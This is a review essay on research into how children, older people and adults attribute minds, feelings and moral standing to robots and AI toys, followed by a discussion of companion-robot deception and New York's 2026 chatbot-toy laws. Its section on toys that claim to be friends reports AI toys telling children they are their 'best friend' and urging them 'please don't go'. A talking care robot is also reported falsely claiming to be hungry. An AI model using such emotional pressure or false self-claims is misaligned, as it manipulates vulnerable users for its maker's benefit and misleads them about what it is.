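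The children also behaved differently with the two dogs. They spent more time touching the live dog and staying within arm's reach of it. They prodded Aibo and picked it up, as they might with an interesting gadget. But they gave both dogs commands equally often, and nearly half of them gently stroked Aibo's hard metallic body at least once.

The children's answers to the moral questions are the hardest to interpret. Two of the five questions asked whether it was all right to throw Aibo in the garbage or to destroy it. Kahn and colleagues point out that a child might object to doing this to an expensive computer because it would be wasteful, and an Aibo cost about $1,500. The children were no more willing to allow hitting Aibo than hitting the live dog, but concern about waste could explain this too, since hitting a robot can break it.

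Reports of this study differ on whether age mattered. Jarrett describes a trend for older children to see Aibo as less real, while Severson and Carlson say the main results did not vary significantly with age. Both could be right, since 72 children split into three age groups are too few to reveal a modest decline reliably.

Ribi, Yokoyama and Turner (2008), in *Comparison of Children's Behavior toward Sony's Robotic Dog AIBO*, studied younger children over a longer period. They visited fourteen children aged three to six in Zurich once a week, for eleven weeks with a live dog and then eleven weeks with an Aibo. The children refused to take part in 18.2 percent of the sessions with the dog and 30.5 percent of those with the robot. When they took part, they approached the robot more often than they approached the dog.

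This may not mean they liked Aibo better. The live dog approached children on its own more often than Aibo did, so they had less need to go to it. *Human–dog relationships as a working framework for exploring human–robot attachment* (Krueger, Mitchell and colleagues, 2021), a review of Aibo studies, adds that most of the children preferred the dog and stroked it more, although they touched Aibo more often. However, the children always saw the dog first, so some may have refused Aibo because they were tired of weekly visits.

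In another experiment, Kahn and other colleagues let 80 children aged three to six play with Aibo and a stuffed dog. Sixty-six percent attributed mental states to Aibo, and according to Krueger and colleagues, the children answered similarly about the stuffed dog. But they explored Aibo more, were more hesitant with it, tried harder to get it to respond, and mistreated it less. They evidently expected only Aibo to react. A young child's "yes" to a question about a toy's feelings is therefore weak evidence of what the child believes.

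### Robovie and the closet

For the 2012 study, which included a small staged injustice, Kahn and colleagues had 90 children, 30 each aged 9, 12 and 15, spend about fifteen minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot from Kyoto. Robovie shook hands, told them about coral, asked for help with a ball that was in its way, and complimented them on their shoes, which it wrongly called orange. It then played a guessing game with them and asked for a hug, and 94 percent of the children hugged it.

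While Robovie was still guessing in the next round, a second experimenter came in and said that it had to go into the closet because nobody needed it any more. Robovie objected that this was unfair. The experimenter replied that Robovie was just a robot and that going into the closet didn't matter to it. Robovie said that this hurt its feelings, and at the closet door it said, "I'm scared of being in the closet." The experimenter put it in anyway, and another researcher then interviewed the child for 50 minutes.

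| What the child said | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie is intelligent | 93% | 73% | 70% | 79% |
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% | 60% |
| Robovie can be my friend | 83% | 87% | 60% | 77% |
| Robovie was right that stopping its turn was unfair | 90% | 100% | 73% | 88% |
| It was wrong to put Robovie in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% | 54% |

The researchers combined the answers into scales for Robovie's mind, social life and moral standing. The 15-year-olds scored lower on each scale than the 9- and 12-year-olds, who did not differ significantly from each other.

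For comparison, 98 percent of the children said it would be wrong to put a person in the closet, and all of them said it was fine to put a broom there. The researchers also applied a stricter test of moral judgment. A child had to say that putting Robovie in the closet was wrong, that it would be wrong even in a country where people did it all the time, and that the reason was fairness or Robovie's welfare. Only 31 percent met all three conditions for Robovie, but even for a person only 74 percent did, so the test excludes many children who clearly do care.

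Children's concern for Robovie had limits. Only 14 percent said that a person could not own it, and 11 percent that a person could not sell it. When the interviewer asked them to imagine aliens visiting an Earth without people and finding robots like Robovie, 63 percent said that the aliens should not sell the robots, and 79 percent that the aliens should not crush them for recycling. Perhaps the children thought that people, unlike aliens, have a claim on the robots because people built them.

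Eight of the 90 children gave Robovie high moral standing but attributed only moderate or little mental and social life to it. Their moral concern did not depend entirely on believing that the robot had a mind. The same was true of the adults whose wish to protect the robot puppy Jennie was stronger than their belief that it could feel.

Robovie can act autonomously, but in this study a person controlled it over a wireless network throughout. This let it behave in more advanced ways than it could have alone, and gave every child almost the same session. The children who called Robovie intelligent were therefore judging words and actions that people had planned. Near the end, the interviewer mentioned another child who thought someone at a nearby computer was controlling the robot, and 81 percent of the children said this child was wrong.

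Knowing about the operator might have changed their other answers. In *The minds of machines*, Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023) cite an experiment by Chernyak and Gary in which five- and seven-year-olds attributed more emotion to an autonomous robot dog than to a remote-controlled one. But the knowledge doesn't always have this effect. In the MIT Media Lab's *making new robot friends*, a researcher describes children who had just learned that a human controlled the robot they were playing with. One boy asked if he could teach the robot to make a paper aeroplane. When the researcher asked whether he wanted to teach her instead, he said no, he wanted to teach the robot.

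Kahn's study has a more serious weakness as evidence of what children believe: Robovie told every child that it had feelings. Children who later said that Robovie had feelings may have inferred this from its behaviour or believed what it told them. A second group of children who saw Robovie go quietly into the closet would have helped to separate these explanations.

### What changes as children grow

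Babies cannot answer questions, so researchers watch where they look and what they copy. *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development* (Flatebø, Tran and colleagues, 2024) reviews 29 studies of children aged 2 to 35 months. Most of the robots were humanoid and followed a fixed program, such as turning to look at an object. Infants and toddlers could understand and learn from robots only in some situations, and often did better when the robot responded to someone's actions.

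In one experiment, 18-month-olds were more likely to follow a robot's gaze if the robot had interacted responsively with other people. The infants may have thought the robot could see, or they may only have learned that its head movements led to interesting things. Gaze-following alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

In *Preschoolers' anthropomorphizing of robots*, Goldman, Baumann and Poulin-Dubois (2023) asked three- and five-year-olds whether various things had biological or mechanical parts inside. Both age groups said that animals had biological parts and ordinary artifacts had mechanical ones, but the three-year-olds seemed confused about robots.

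In *A Robot Is Not Worth Another*, Manzi, Peretti and colleagues (2020) showed Italian children aged five, seven and nine a picture of a person and a picture of a robot, either Nao or Robovie. Nao has legs, hands and a more detailed face than Robovie, which has wheels and no hands. For each picture, the children answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five each about perception, emotion, wishes and intentions, imagination, and knowledge. The analysis covered 144 children.

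On average, the children said yes to 4.6 of every five questions about the person and 2.7 of every five about the robot. Five-year-olds attributed more to the robots than older children did, and the type of robot made little difference to them. Seven- and nine-year-olds attributed more to Nao than to Robovie. The published averages, 3.98 for the Nao group and 3.4 for the Robovie group, include the children's answers about the person, so the difference in their answers about the robots alone was probably larger.

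Five-year-olds also attributed less to the person than older children did, so part of the age difference may come from how well they coped with the questions. The children judged only a still picture, so their answers are weak evidence of how they would respond to a Robovie that chats and asks for a hug. This difference in method could be why belief in robots' minds fell between five and seven in this study, whereas Kahn's 12-year-olds attributed as much to the robot as his 9-year-olds did.

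Flanagan and colleagues interviewed 127 children aged 4 to 11 about Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and Nao. The children attributed some mental abilities to all three, though older children did so less. Their answers also varied with what each machine does. Alexa, for example, can talk but cannot move around a room as a Roomba does.

The children's answers formed three clusters, which the researchers describe as having experiences, having a mind, and deserving moral treatment. The moral cluster shows that children's views of how people should treat a machine are partly separate from their views of what it can feel. Adults' answers in the surveys by Weisman and colleagues formed clusters for body, heart and mind instead. Those surveys did not ask whether anyone may hit or yell at the robot, so the difference doesn't show that children divide up minds differently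 from adults.

Flanagan and colleagues also told children about accidents, such as a Roomba running over somebody's toe or Alexa saying something that made a person cry. The interviewer asked whether the machine had done it on purpose and whether it could have chosen to do something else. The second question was necessary because a child who says a machine acted "on purpose" might mean only that it did what it was built to do. Answers to the second question changed with age, which the researchers take as a sign that children gradually learn machines' limitations.

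Older children sometimes attribute more of a mind to robots than younger children do. Fujisaki, Kurata and Asao (2007), in *Children's Understanding of "Talking" vs. "Action" Robot Dogs*, filmed 53 pairs of five- and six-year-olds playing with either Aibo or a robot dog that spoke human words. The six-year-olds talked to the robots more than the five-year-olds did, and more of them described Aibo in mental terms. In an older study cited by Severson and Carlson, five-year-olds said that robots have no brain, while seven- and eleven-year-olds said that robots have one, but not the same as a person's. A child who has learned that people think with their brains may reasonably decide that a machine that seems to think must have something similar.

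### A boy, a robot and a toy bear called Drew

In *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom gave children and adults the same short stories, in which somebody pushes a character named Drew to the ground or calls him a mean name. Drew was a boy, a robot or a toy bear, depending on the group. Participants said how much the act hurt Drew, whether the offender should get in trouble, and what Drew could do and feel. The researchers scored each answer from 0 ("no") to 3 ("a lot").

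| Average rating | Boy | Robot | Toy bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency, children | 2.26 | 2.19 | 0.90 |
| Agency, adults | 2.49 | 1.79 | 0.35 |
| Experience, children | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Experience, adults | 2.63 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| How much Drew was hurt, children | 2.78 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| How much Drew was hurt, adults | 2.27 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

The 116 children, aged 4 to 13, and the 156 adults roughly agreed on whether a robot can remember, plan, communicate and control itself, but disagreed about whether it can be angry, afraid, hungry or happy. Adults rated the robot's capacity to feel about as low as the bear's. Children thought that someone who mistreated the robot deserved about as much punishment as someone who mistreated the boy.

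In a further experiment, as children got older, they tended to deny that robots have feelings and granted them less moral standing. Adults who rated Drew higher for experience thought he was hurt more, but their ratings of his agency made no reliable difference. So growing up seems to involve deciding that robots lack feelings, more than deciding that they don't think.

The children's ratings of the bear are a reason for caution. On average, they said the toy bear was hurt more than "a little bit", although they rated its capacity to feel much lower. When the researchers counted only yes or no, the answers about harm did not differ reliably between the boy, the robot and the bear. "Hurt" might mean "damaged" when somebody pushes a robot over, but calling it a mean name does no physical damage. A simpler explanation is that the children were describing Drew as a character who was hurt in an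 illustrated story. If they answered that way about the bear, some of them probably did so about the robot too.

### Whether children believe or pretend

Severson and Carlson's paper focuses on the problem that a child who says a robot is sad may believe it, may be pretending, or may be confused about what is real. Pretence is an obvious possibility, since roughly two-thirds of children aged three to seven pretend to be a character, have an invisible companion or give a toy a personality. These games become rarer with age. About a third of nine-year-olds report an imaginary companion, compared with 9 percent of twelve-year-olds.

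Severson and Carlson's main argument against pretence is that children lack creative control over a robot. A child playing with a plain teddy bear decides whether it is brave or shy and what it says next, but engineers have already decided these things for a robot. In this respect a robot resembles Batman or Cinderella, whose personalities come from books and films. Children usually play with such characters by pretending to *be* them. Severson and Carlson would expect ordinary pretence if the child had built or controlled the robot.

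This argument shows that playing with a robot differs from playing with a teddy bear, but not that children believe the robot has feelings. People can also join in a pretence that somebody else designed, as Clark and Fischer think adults do with robots. For example, a girl who makes tea for a Cinderella doll is pretending, even though she didn't invent Cinderella.

The Robovie results are a better argument that children were not just pretending. Among twelve-year-olds, 70 percent said that Robovie had feelings, compared with 67 percent of nine-year-olds. If children attributed feelings to it the way they invent imaginary friends, the older group should have done so much less often. However, twelve-year-olds may still enjoy pretending when an adult sets up the game, even if they no longer have imaginary friends or would rather not admit to them.

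Confusion is less likely in general, because children understand from about the age of four that fictional characters are not real. Exceptions include Santa Claus and the Tooth Fairy, whom children accept largely because adults encourage them to. Researchers may unintentionally encourage similar beliefs about robots. In the closet study, each child watched an adult argue with Robovie about where a coral came from and finally admit that the robot was right. A child could reasonably conclude that adults think Robovie knows things. The second experimenter, however, then said the opposite.

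Severson and Carlson suggest several ways to test whether children are pretending when they attribute feelings to robots. Researchers could ask children to sort robots, people and dolls into "real", "pretend" or both. They could also check whether children who pretend more readily attribute more to robots. Children with imaginary companions tend to do better on tests of theory of mind, so if attributing feelings to robots is a kind of pretence, these children might attribute more. Researchers could also compare what children say with what they do, since the preschoolers who described Aibo and the stuffed dog in similar terms treated them differently.

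### Whether robots are a new kind of thing

Some of the same psychologists have proposed that neither "living" nor "not living" fits how children think about robots. In *The new ontological category hypothesis in human-robot interaction*, Kahn, Reichert and colleagues (2011) suggest that robots with personalities may represent a new ontological category, or basic kind of being. In the closet study, 14 percent of the children said Robovie was a living being and 48 percent said it was not. The other 38 percent would not choose either, and one of them described it as "half living, half not".

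Severson and Carlson list five kinds of evidence that the proposal needs. Children's judgements must cut across the usual categories, and they do, since four-year-olds rarely say that a robot is alive or has a biological body but many say that it can think and feel. The judgements must also be sincere, but nobody has established that they are. Children should also see a robot's abilities as serving a similar function to ours but working differently, and the seven-year-olds who attributed a different sort of brain to robots seem to have thought this.

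The remaining two kinds of evidence concern change over time. If the category is real, children should not simply grow out of it. Reinecke's results count against the proposal, at least for feelings, which adults almost entirely denied to the robot. Adults still attributed agency to it, but they can think that a machine plans and remembers without needing a new category for it. Finally, children who grow up with more advanced robots should be more inclined than earlier generations to see them as a distinct kind of being. To test this, researchers would have to follow several generations of children as they grow up.

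A child who says a robot is "in between" might also just be unsure. Researchers could ask the same children about a plant, a candle flame and a remote-controlled car. If the children put those in between as well, the answer would reflect the difficulty of the word "living" more than their view of robots.

Some children seem to fit robots into existing categories. Bartlett, Estivill-Castro and Seymon (2004), in *Dogs or Robots*, found that adults saw Aibo as more like a machine, while children saw it as more like a dog. Pointing out the features that make something a robot was not enough to change the children's minds. Calling Aibo a kind of dog means broadening the category of dogs, but it doesn't require a new category of being.

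### Talking AI toys

Most of these studies used robots that had a limited set of responses or were controlled by a person. Toys that use language models can answer almost anything on their own. Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, watched eight children aged 6 to 11 play with three such toys, Grok, Grem and Gabbo, at the University of Washington in October 2025. All three are plush toys from the company Curio and use the same conversational AI.

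The children began as if they were meeting someone new, asking for the toys' names, birthdays and favourite colours. When one toy said its favourite number was seven, three children squealed and one hugged it. A girl called Ivy (the names are pseudonyms) was disappointed that Gabbo had no phone number, and said it needed one "so it can talk to us whenever they want". She spoke as though the toy would carry on with its life after she went home.

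They also tested its body and knowledge. A boy called Elias tickled a toy's toes and was sorry that it didn't laugh. Joon set harder and harder sums, and cheered when the toy finally failed to understand one. Logan thought it was weird for a "stuffie" to know 12 times 12. None of these children objected to a machine doing arithmetic, but some evidently expected something soft and cuddly to know less.

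Conversation often broke down. Only "go to sleep" switched a toy off, so "go to bed" did nothing. Elias complained that his toy "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". Children repeated themselves, shouted, shook the toys and banged them on the head, and Elias and his partner told one it was under arrest. UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026) reports that they went on to call the toys "ugly" and "evil" and joked about throwing them into the ocean.

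Dangol and colleagues see much of the children's insulting behaviour as a way of testing what the toys could do. Children also hit ordinary toys and pretend to arrest each other, so we can't tell from the insults whether they thought the robot toys had no feelings, or thought they did and wanted to hurt them.

A study of eight children can show that a behavior occurs, but it is too small to show how common the behavior is. If three in ten children would insult a toy like this, a random group of eight would include at least one of them 94 percent of the time. If only one in twenty would, about two in three such groups would include none. Even if all eight children in a random sample did the same thing, the proportion of all children who would do it could be as low as 63 percent.

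These eight children were not a random sample either, because they belonged to a group that regularly helps researchers design technology and so had practice at finding fault with it. They played in twos and threes, where one child's joke can set off the others, and adults suggested things to try when play stalled. The sessions are good evidence that a fluent voice doesn't guarantee that children will treat a toy as a friend, but they can't show how a six-year-old would behave alone with such a toy after a month.

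The study also bears on Severson and Carlson's point about creative control. When children asked a toy to "get mad" or proposed putting it in timeout, it refused to play along and said that it was there to chat and have fun. A child can give a teddy bear any role. Jason Yip, one of the researchers, told UW News, "Now the script has been flipped and the toy has this imitation of imagination."

*If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) describes ToyTalk, a newer system that gives children back some of that control. Young children use it to turn a toy they already have into a talking one. They decide what its AI version should be like, then talk to it and test it. They don't fully control the result, because the language model may produce a character different from the one they had in mind. Researchers could use such a system to test Severson and Carlson's prediction. If creative control encourages pretence,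 children who have designed their own talking rabbit should be more willing to say its feelings are "just pretend" than children given the same rabbit ready-made.

What adults say about a robot may also matter. In the experiment reported in *The Minds That Matter*, children were more willing to be friends with robots that had any of three kinds of mental capacity, based on the body, heart and mind clusters from the adult surveys, than with a control robot that had none. The average friendship score was 1.27 for the control robot, 1.75 for the robot with bodily experiences such as hunger, 1.98 for the one with social emotions (heart) and 2.03 for the one that could perceive and remember (mind). The last two scores did not differ reliably. Older children were less willing than younger ones to befriend any of the robots.

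## Observation of companion robots in homes and care

Care home residents may spend months with the same robot cat, whereas the children in the closet study knew Robovie for about fifteen minutes. Researchers in care homes can therefore see what people do with a robot once it is no longer new. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) reviews 26 studies of how people with dementia respond to social robots.

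### Robots in dementia care

The studies included 558 people, with 2 to 138 in each. Just over half of the studies took place in Europe. They used 21 robots, 12 of them modelled on animals. In 21 of the studies, people could do as they liked with the robot. In the other five, someone led an activity such as exercise or a conversation about music. Most studies lasted between four and twelve weeks, though some consisted of a single session and one continued for nine months.

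Many people treated the robots as living things. Someone thought MiRo, which was switched off, might be sick. A woman asked whether a robot cat was injured, because she had never seen it walk. Several people changed their tone of voice and handled the robot as they would a baby or small child when they were with Lovot (a robot pet), Hiro (a robot baby) or Telenoid (a robot through which a person speaks remotely). One person guessed that the humanoid robot Pepper "must be eleven or twelve years old". When Hiro cried, a woman with severe dementia tried to undress it, apparently to check its nappy.

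People also read feelings into the movements of Paro, the robot seal. When Paro cooed and looked at a hospital patient called Max, he asked whether it liked him. Paro then leaned on him and lowered its head, and Max laughed and said he thought it had liked him. After it cooed and looked at him again, he decided that it did like him and cheered.

Max may have got this idea from the staff. One of them told him that Paro was a social robot with sensors in its whiskers, but staff also suggested that it liked him and asked what he thought it was trying to say. Staff presented Hiro as if it were a human baby, and the people speaking through Telenoid often used a voice changer to sound like a child. Unsurprisingly, people then spoke to these robots as they would to children. Only seven of the 26 papers describe how anyone introduced the robot, so we can't tell how often people presented robots in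 these ways.

Most of the evidence is also second-hand. Researchers and carers usually recorded what people did and interpreted it, although many people with mild dementia can explain their own experience.

Some people changed their minds about what the robot was. One participant took a robot cat for a machine on some days and for a real cat on others, depending partly on whether it purred and seemed to breathe. Another told Paro "I love you", but also said, "I am scratching his tummy. There are his batteries. He's not dead yet." The stances Datteri lists, such as realism and fictionalism, are easiest to apply to people whose beliefs stay fairly stable. When beliefs shift like this, an answer may be a poor guide to what the person believes later the same day.

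Kindness towards a robot does not show which stance a person takes. One person who knew that a cat was a robot still said, "the poor cat has got two broken legs. Good job it's not real!" The depiction account predicts this, since the speaker pities the depicted cat while knowing that no real cat is there. The account fits less well when residents ask whether the cat needs feeding or letting out. Some became distressed when it meowed and they could not give it what they thought it wanted. One resident screamed and went looking for a robot dog after staff took it away to clean it and replace its batteries.

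### Aibo funerals and floor cleaners

Aibo owners without dementia have also put a lot of effort into their robots. Sony stopped repairing the first generation of Aibo in 2014, and a Japanese company founded by former Sony engineers took over the work. Nobody made new parts any more, so the engineers used parts from Aibos that no longer worked. From 2015, a Buddhist temple in Chiba, near Tokyo, held funerals for these robots before the engineers took them apart.

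These funerals don't show that owners believed their robots had minds or souls, though some may have. Temples in Japan also hold services for old dolls and broken sewing needles, and few people think a needle feels anything. A service can be a way of giving thanks or of making it easier to part with something. Paying to repair an Aibo shows that the owner wants that particular robot back, but not necessarily that the owner thinks it has a mind. People also repair a grandfather's watch when a new one would be cheaper.

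People name their robot vacuum cleaners, and some mourn them when they break. Yet in the survey by Ladak and colleagues, the Roomba scored close to zero for the capacity to feel. Owners might have rated it higher than the general public did, but they can miss a robot without believing that it feels, because grief is about their own loss. An owner who refused to leave an Aibo in a cupboard because it would be lonely there would be better evidence of such a belief.

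Wang and colleagues reviewed a study of Sanne, a floor-washing robot with some animal-like features, in Danish dementia care. Staff introduced it seven times as a floor cleaner, six times as a cat and five times as "it". One resident ordered Sanne about and looked angry when it didn't obey. At other times she called herself its "Mama" and coaxed it to come to her. Another called it a little dog and stroked it, then noticed that it was hard on top. People can evidently treat a cleaning machine as a pet, although staff had sometimes introduced this one as a cat.

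### The kicked robot dog

Pity is better evidence than grief, because a person who pities a robot is responding to something bad that seems to be happening to it. In February 2015, the company Boston Dynamics released a video in which people kicked its four-legged robot Spot to show how well it kept its balance. *I saw it on YouTube!* (Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel, 2020) describes the outrage that followed. One person wrote on Twitter, "I actually felt sorry for this one when it was kicked", and added that it looked very like a dog. The animal rights group PETA said that it would not lose sleep over the incident and that kicking a robot was far better than kicking a real dog, but that most reasonable people find even the idea of such violence inappropriate.

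Later that year, someone wrecked Hitchbot, a robot that had hitchhiked across Canada and was starting a journey across the United States. Thousands of people expressed sympathy, and some apologised directly to the robot on Twitter. These apologies were also messages to other readers, so they may express shame about people more than a belief that the robot suffered.

Küster and colleagues tested whether seeing someone mistreat a robot makes people attribute more of a mind to it. Earlier experiments had found that people attribute more of a mind to a victim of deliberate harm, even if the victim is a corpse. The researchers had 160 adults each watch one of five online videos. Two showed what Spot and the humanoid robot Atlas could do, two showed people hitting or pushing the same robots, and one showed a Roomba.

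Mistreatment did not raise ratings of either robot's mind. Participants rated Spot as less conscious if they had watched people mistreat it than if they had watched it open a door. Mistreatment of Atlas made participants more willing to say that it deserved compassion and protection, but did not reliably change how conscious they rated it. So people can feel more protective towards a robot without attributing more of a mind to it, as the survey results for the robot puppy Jennie also suggested.

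These participants were also much calmer about Spot than people on Twitter had been. On a scale from 1 (definitely wrong) to 7 (definitely right), they rated the treatment of Spot 3.91 on average, close to the midpoint. People who felt nothing about the video in 2015 had little reason to tweet about it, so we can't tell from the tweets how common pity for Spot was, only that some viewers felt it.

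Each video had only about 32 viewers, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. The videos also differed in other ways besides the mistreatment, and Küster and colleagues think that Spot's surprising skill with the door may explain its high rating. Viewers could also see that the engineers were testing the robot, which may have made the blows seem acceptable regardless of what viewers thought Spot could feel.

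### Therapy with dogs and robot dogs

If a robot dog helped people as much as a real one does, people might conclude that the two have something important in common. *A randomized controlled trial of the effects of dog-assisted versus robot dog-assisted* (Van Der Steen, Kamphorst and Griffioen, 2025) compared them in the Netherlands. It included 65 children aged 7 to 16, of whom 31 had autism and 34 had Down syndrome. Twenty-four had five weekly sessions with a therapist and a dog, 21 had similar sessions with a robot dog, and 20 had no treatment during the study.

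The robot was CHiP, a toy about 30 centimetres long. It obeys simple commands, follows a child who wears a special wristband, and acts "angry" if someone pushes it. The children practised recognising emotions and led the dog or robot through an obstacle course they had built. CHiP could not learn to wait and stay, so the children in its group had a short discussion about friendship instead.

Parents rated six kinds of social and emotional skill before the sessions, just after them, and four to six weeks later. Average scores rose in all three groups between the first and second ratings. The groups differed mainly on the scales for emotional attunement, which includes comforting people who are sad, and emotion regulation, which includes not having sudden outbursts.

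| Skill and group | Before | Just after | 4–6 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional attunement, dog | 2.94 | 3.09 | 3.23 |
| Emotional attunement, robot dog | 2.97 | 3.19 | 3.07 |
| Emotional attunement, no treatment | 3.03 | 3.15 | 3.03 |
| Emotion regulation, dog | 2.83 | 3.18 | 3.18 |
| Emotion regulation, robot dog | 2.97 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Emotion regulation, no treatment | 2.98 | 3.05 | 3.15 |

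In the main analysis, children who worked with a dog improved more in emotional attunement than untreated children. Their advantage in emotion regulation was just short of statistical significance. The analysis found no reliable differences on the other four scales (social confidence, conversation, social understanding and social motivation). A second analysis, based on how much each child had changed, found that emotion regulation improved more with the dog than with the robot or no treatment, at least immediately after the sessions.

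The evidence that dogs work better is fairly weak. Just after the sessions, emotional attunement had risen slightly more in the robot group than in the dog group. The dog group did better on that scale only at the last rating, when 24 percent of the data was missing. Parents also knew which treatment their child had received, and may have expected more from a real dog.

The researchers randomly assigned children to the dog or to no treatment, but recruited the robot group separately and later, around the time of the pandemic. One of them led all the robot sessions at a university, whereas various therapists led the dog sessions with their own dogs. Any difference between the dog and robot groups could therefore be due to the therapist, the place or the timing.

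Even a perfect trial with equal outcomes would not show that CHiP has a dog's mind. The children might have benefited from the therapist's attention or from having something new to do each week, and a real dog's feelings might have contributed nothing. To find out whether the robot's behaviour mattered, researchers would need another group that did the same exercises with a stuffed dog.

Unequal outcomes would not show that the robot has no mind, either. Children may relax more with a dog just because it is warm and soft. But the difference could also reflect limits in the robot's behaviour. Van Der Steen and colleagues describe CHiP as limited in its ability to engage in real give and take. If children learn to notice others' feelings by noticing a dog's, they would learn less from a toy with a few fixed displays. A better-designed robot might overcome this shortcoming without feeling anything.

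### Whether companion robots deceive people

Some philosophers object to robot pets even when the robots help people. In *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002), Robert Sparrow argued that people must delude themselves about their relationship with a robot pet to benefit much from owning it. He thought that people have a weak duty to see the world accurately, and that makers act wrongly if their robots depend on this delusion or encourage it.

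Other critics disagree about what counts as deception, and Wang and colleagues describe several definitions. Matthias thinks a robot deceives if it suggests a mental or emotional ability it doesn't have. Sharkey and Sharkey likewise think creating an illusion of mental states is deceptive in itself. Sorell and Draper think a robot is deceptive only if its design misleads people into believing it is a real person or animal.

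Whether Paro, the robot seal, deceived Max depends on which of these definitions we use. Staff had told him that Paro was a robot, so by Sorell and Draper's definition it did not deceive him unless he later took it for a real seal. By Matthias's definition it did, assuming that its cooing and gaze suggest an affection it doesn't have. Sorell and Draper's definition seems too narrow, because a person can know that a robot is a machine and still wrongly believe that it loves her. But Matthias's seems too broad, because a puppet also suggests feelings it lacks, and we don't usually say that it deceives its audience.

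Defenders of companion robots reply that comfort does not depend on false belief. People can suspend disbelief, as they do at the theatre, and enjoy the robot while knowing what it is. Some people in the dementia studies apparently did this. In one study of Paro, people with mild dementia chose to treat it as a real seal although they knew it was a robot. Some of Sanne's users also chose whether to play along with the idea that it was a cat.

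This reply is convincing for people who can make that choice, but not everyone can. The woman who seemed to be checking Hiro's nappy had severe dementia, and she may not have been pretending. Wang and colleagues suggest that a robot's sounds and movements produce a quick impression that it is alive, which slower reflection normally corrects. Dementia can weaken this correction, more on some days than others. They therefore think deception becomes a problem when people suspend disbelief without realizing it.

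They also acknowledge that such illusions may be what makes the robots helpful. If so, the comfort would partly depend on false belief. Researchers could test this by telling some residents that the robot is a machine, letting others form their own impression of the same robot, and comparing how calm each group became. They would also need better measurements of the benefits. Only nine of the 26 studies measured outcomes with numbers, and many of the measured improvements, such as those in well-being, were not statistically significant.

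Carers sometimes deceive people with dementia for their own good. Wang and colleagues mention a man whose wife became upset whenever he said goodbye, so he told her he was going shopping. He could judge what she needed to hear at that moment, but a robot cat meows whether the sound soothes or worries the resident.

Wang and colleagues recommend explaining simply what the robot can do, and going along with a person's mistaken impressions without encouraging them. By this standard, the staff were right to tell Max about the sensors in Paro's whiskers, but should not have told him that the robot liked him. They also suggest keeping some machine-like features to remind people that they are holding a robot.

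A robot that talks can make false claims about itself outright. Ryan, a robot with an animated face and a female voice, told people with dementia that it was feeling hungry. One of them later said, "I would like to take her out to dinner, but she wasn't hungry." Designers could remove such lines without limiting the robot's ability to talk about music or family.

### Toys that claim to be friends

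Makers of companion robots promise loyalty and affection, as Colin Angle does for the Familiar. Some AI toys go further and call themselves children's friends. Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews technology for families, tested several of these toys. CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026) reports that the toys agreed when testers said "I think you're my best friend", and that one of the toys' phrases was "I really look forward to our chats." Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) reports that at a US Senate hearing in January 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn objected that a robot called Miko told children "I'm your best friend" and "please don't go!"

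The US Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a consumer organisation, found something similar in 2025. It tested four toys (*Advocates warn parents about AI toys*, The Mining Journal, 2025) and reported that two of them at times discouraged testers from leaving (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). Tests like these show that a toy can make such remarks, but not how often a child at home would hear them.

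These remarks could mislead a child more than Aibo's wagging tail does, because she has to interpret a wag, while a toy that says "please don't go" tells her that it wants her to stay. Robovie also put its supposed feelings into words when it said it was scared of the closet. A toy that sounds sad when a child stops playing also gives her a reason to continue, which may benefit its maker more than her.

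On 24 November 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed a five-year ban on making and selling chatbot toys in the state. It starts on 22 February 2027, after the holiday shopping season, and carries penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation. GeekRadar's *New York’s chatbot toy ban starts in February* (2026) explains that the ban covers toys for children aged 12 or under that contain an "AI companion". The law defines this as a system designed to simulate a lasting human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted about feelings, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The ban does not cover a toy bear that only plays recorded stories.

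The Toy Association, an industry group, opposes such bans and would rather study the toys first. New York plans to study them during the ban. The original bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), required officials to report within four years on the toys' risks and benefits, including whether children become emotionally attached to or dependent on them. By June 2026, the California Senate had passed a similar bill and members of Congress had introduced a federal one, but a Maryland bill had failed, according to Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys*.

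Another New York law has applied to AI companions for users of any age since November 2025. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* explains that operators must remind users that they are dealing with an AI and not a human. This doesn't address the mistake that matters most with a companion robot, which is believing that it has feelings. Many children think that Aibo can have feelings without being alive, so a child who is reminded that a toy isn't human may still believe that it will miss her.

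In 2026 New York's legislators also passed a bill that prohibits chatbots for minors from having features that simulate emotional relationships, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*. Robot pets that don't speak probably fall outside the toy ban, even if they are made for children and can whine when a child leaves for school.

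## How fiction and public expectations shape judgements of robot minds

People who live with a robot cat or a talking toy can see for themselves what it does, but most other people know robots mainly from films, television and the news. When Horstmann and Krämer surveyed 433 adults for *Great Expectations?* (2019), only 46 had had contact with a social robot, but respondents remembered an average of nine of the 25 fictional robots listed. Fictional robots could therefore affect what people believe about a real one before they meet it.

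### Child-like and pet-like minds in fiction

Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001) begins with a robot that has no feelings. A professor stabs her hand and asks what he did to her feelings, and she replies that he did it to her hand. The professor wants to build a robot child that can love, and his company later gives one, David, to a couple whose son is in suspended animation. Monica, the mother, reads David a list of words that permanently attaches him to her. He starts to call her Mommy, worries that she will die, and competes with her son when the boy recovers. After she abandons David in a forest, he searches for the Blue Fairy from *Pinocchio* because he thinks Monica will love him if the fairy makes him a real boy.

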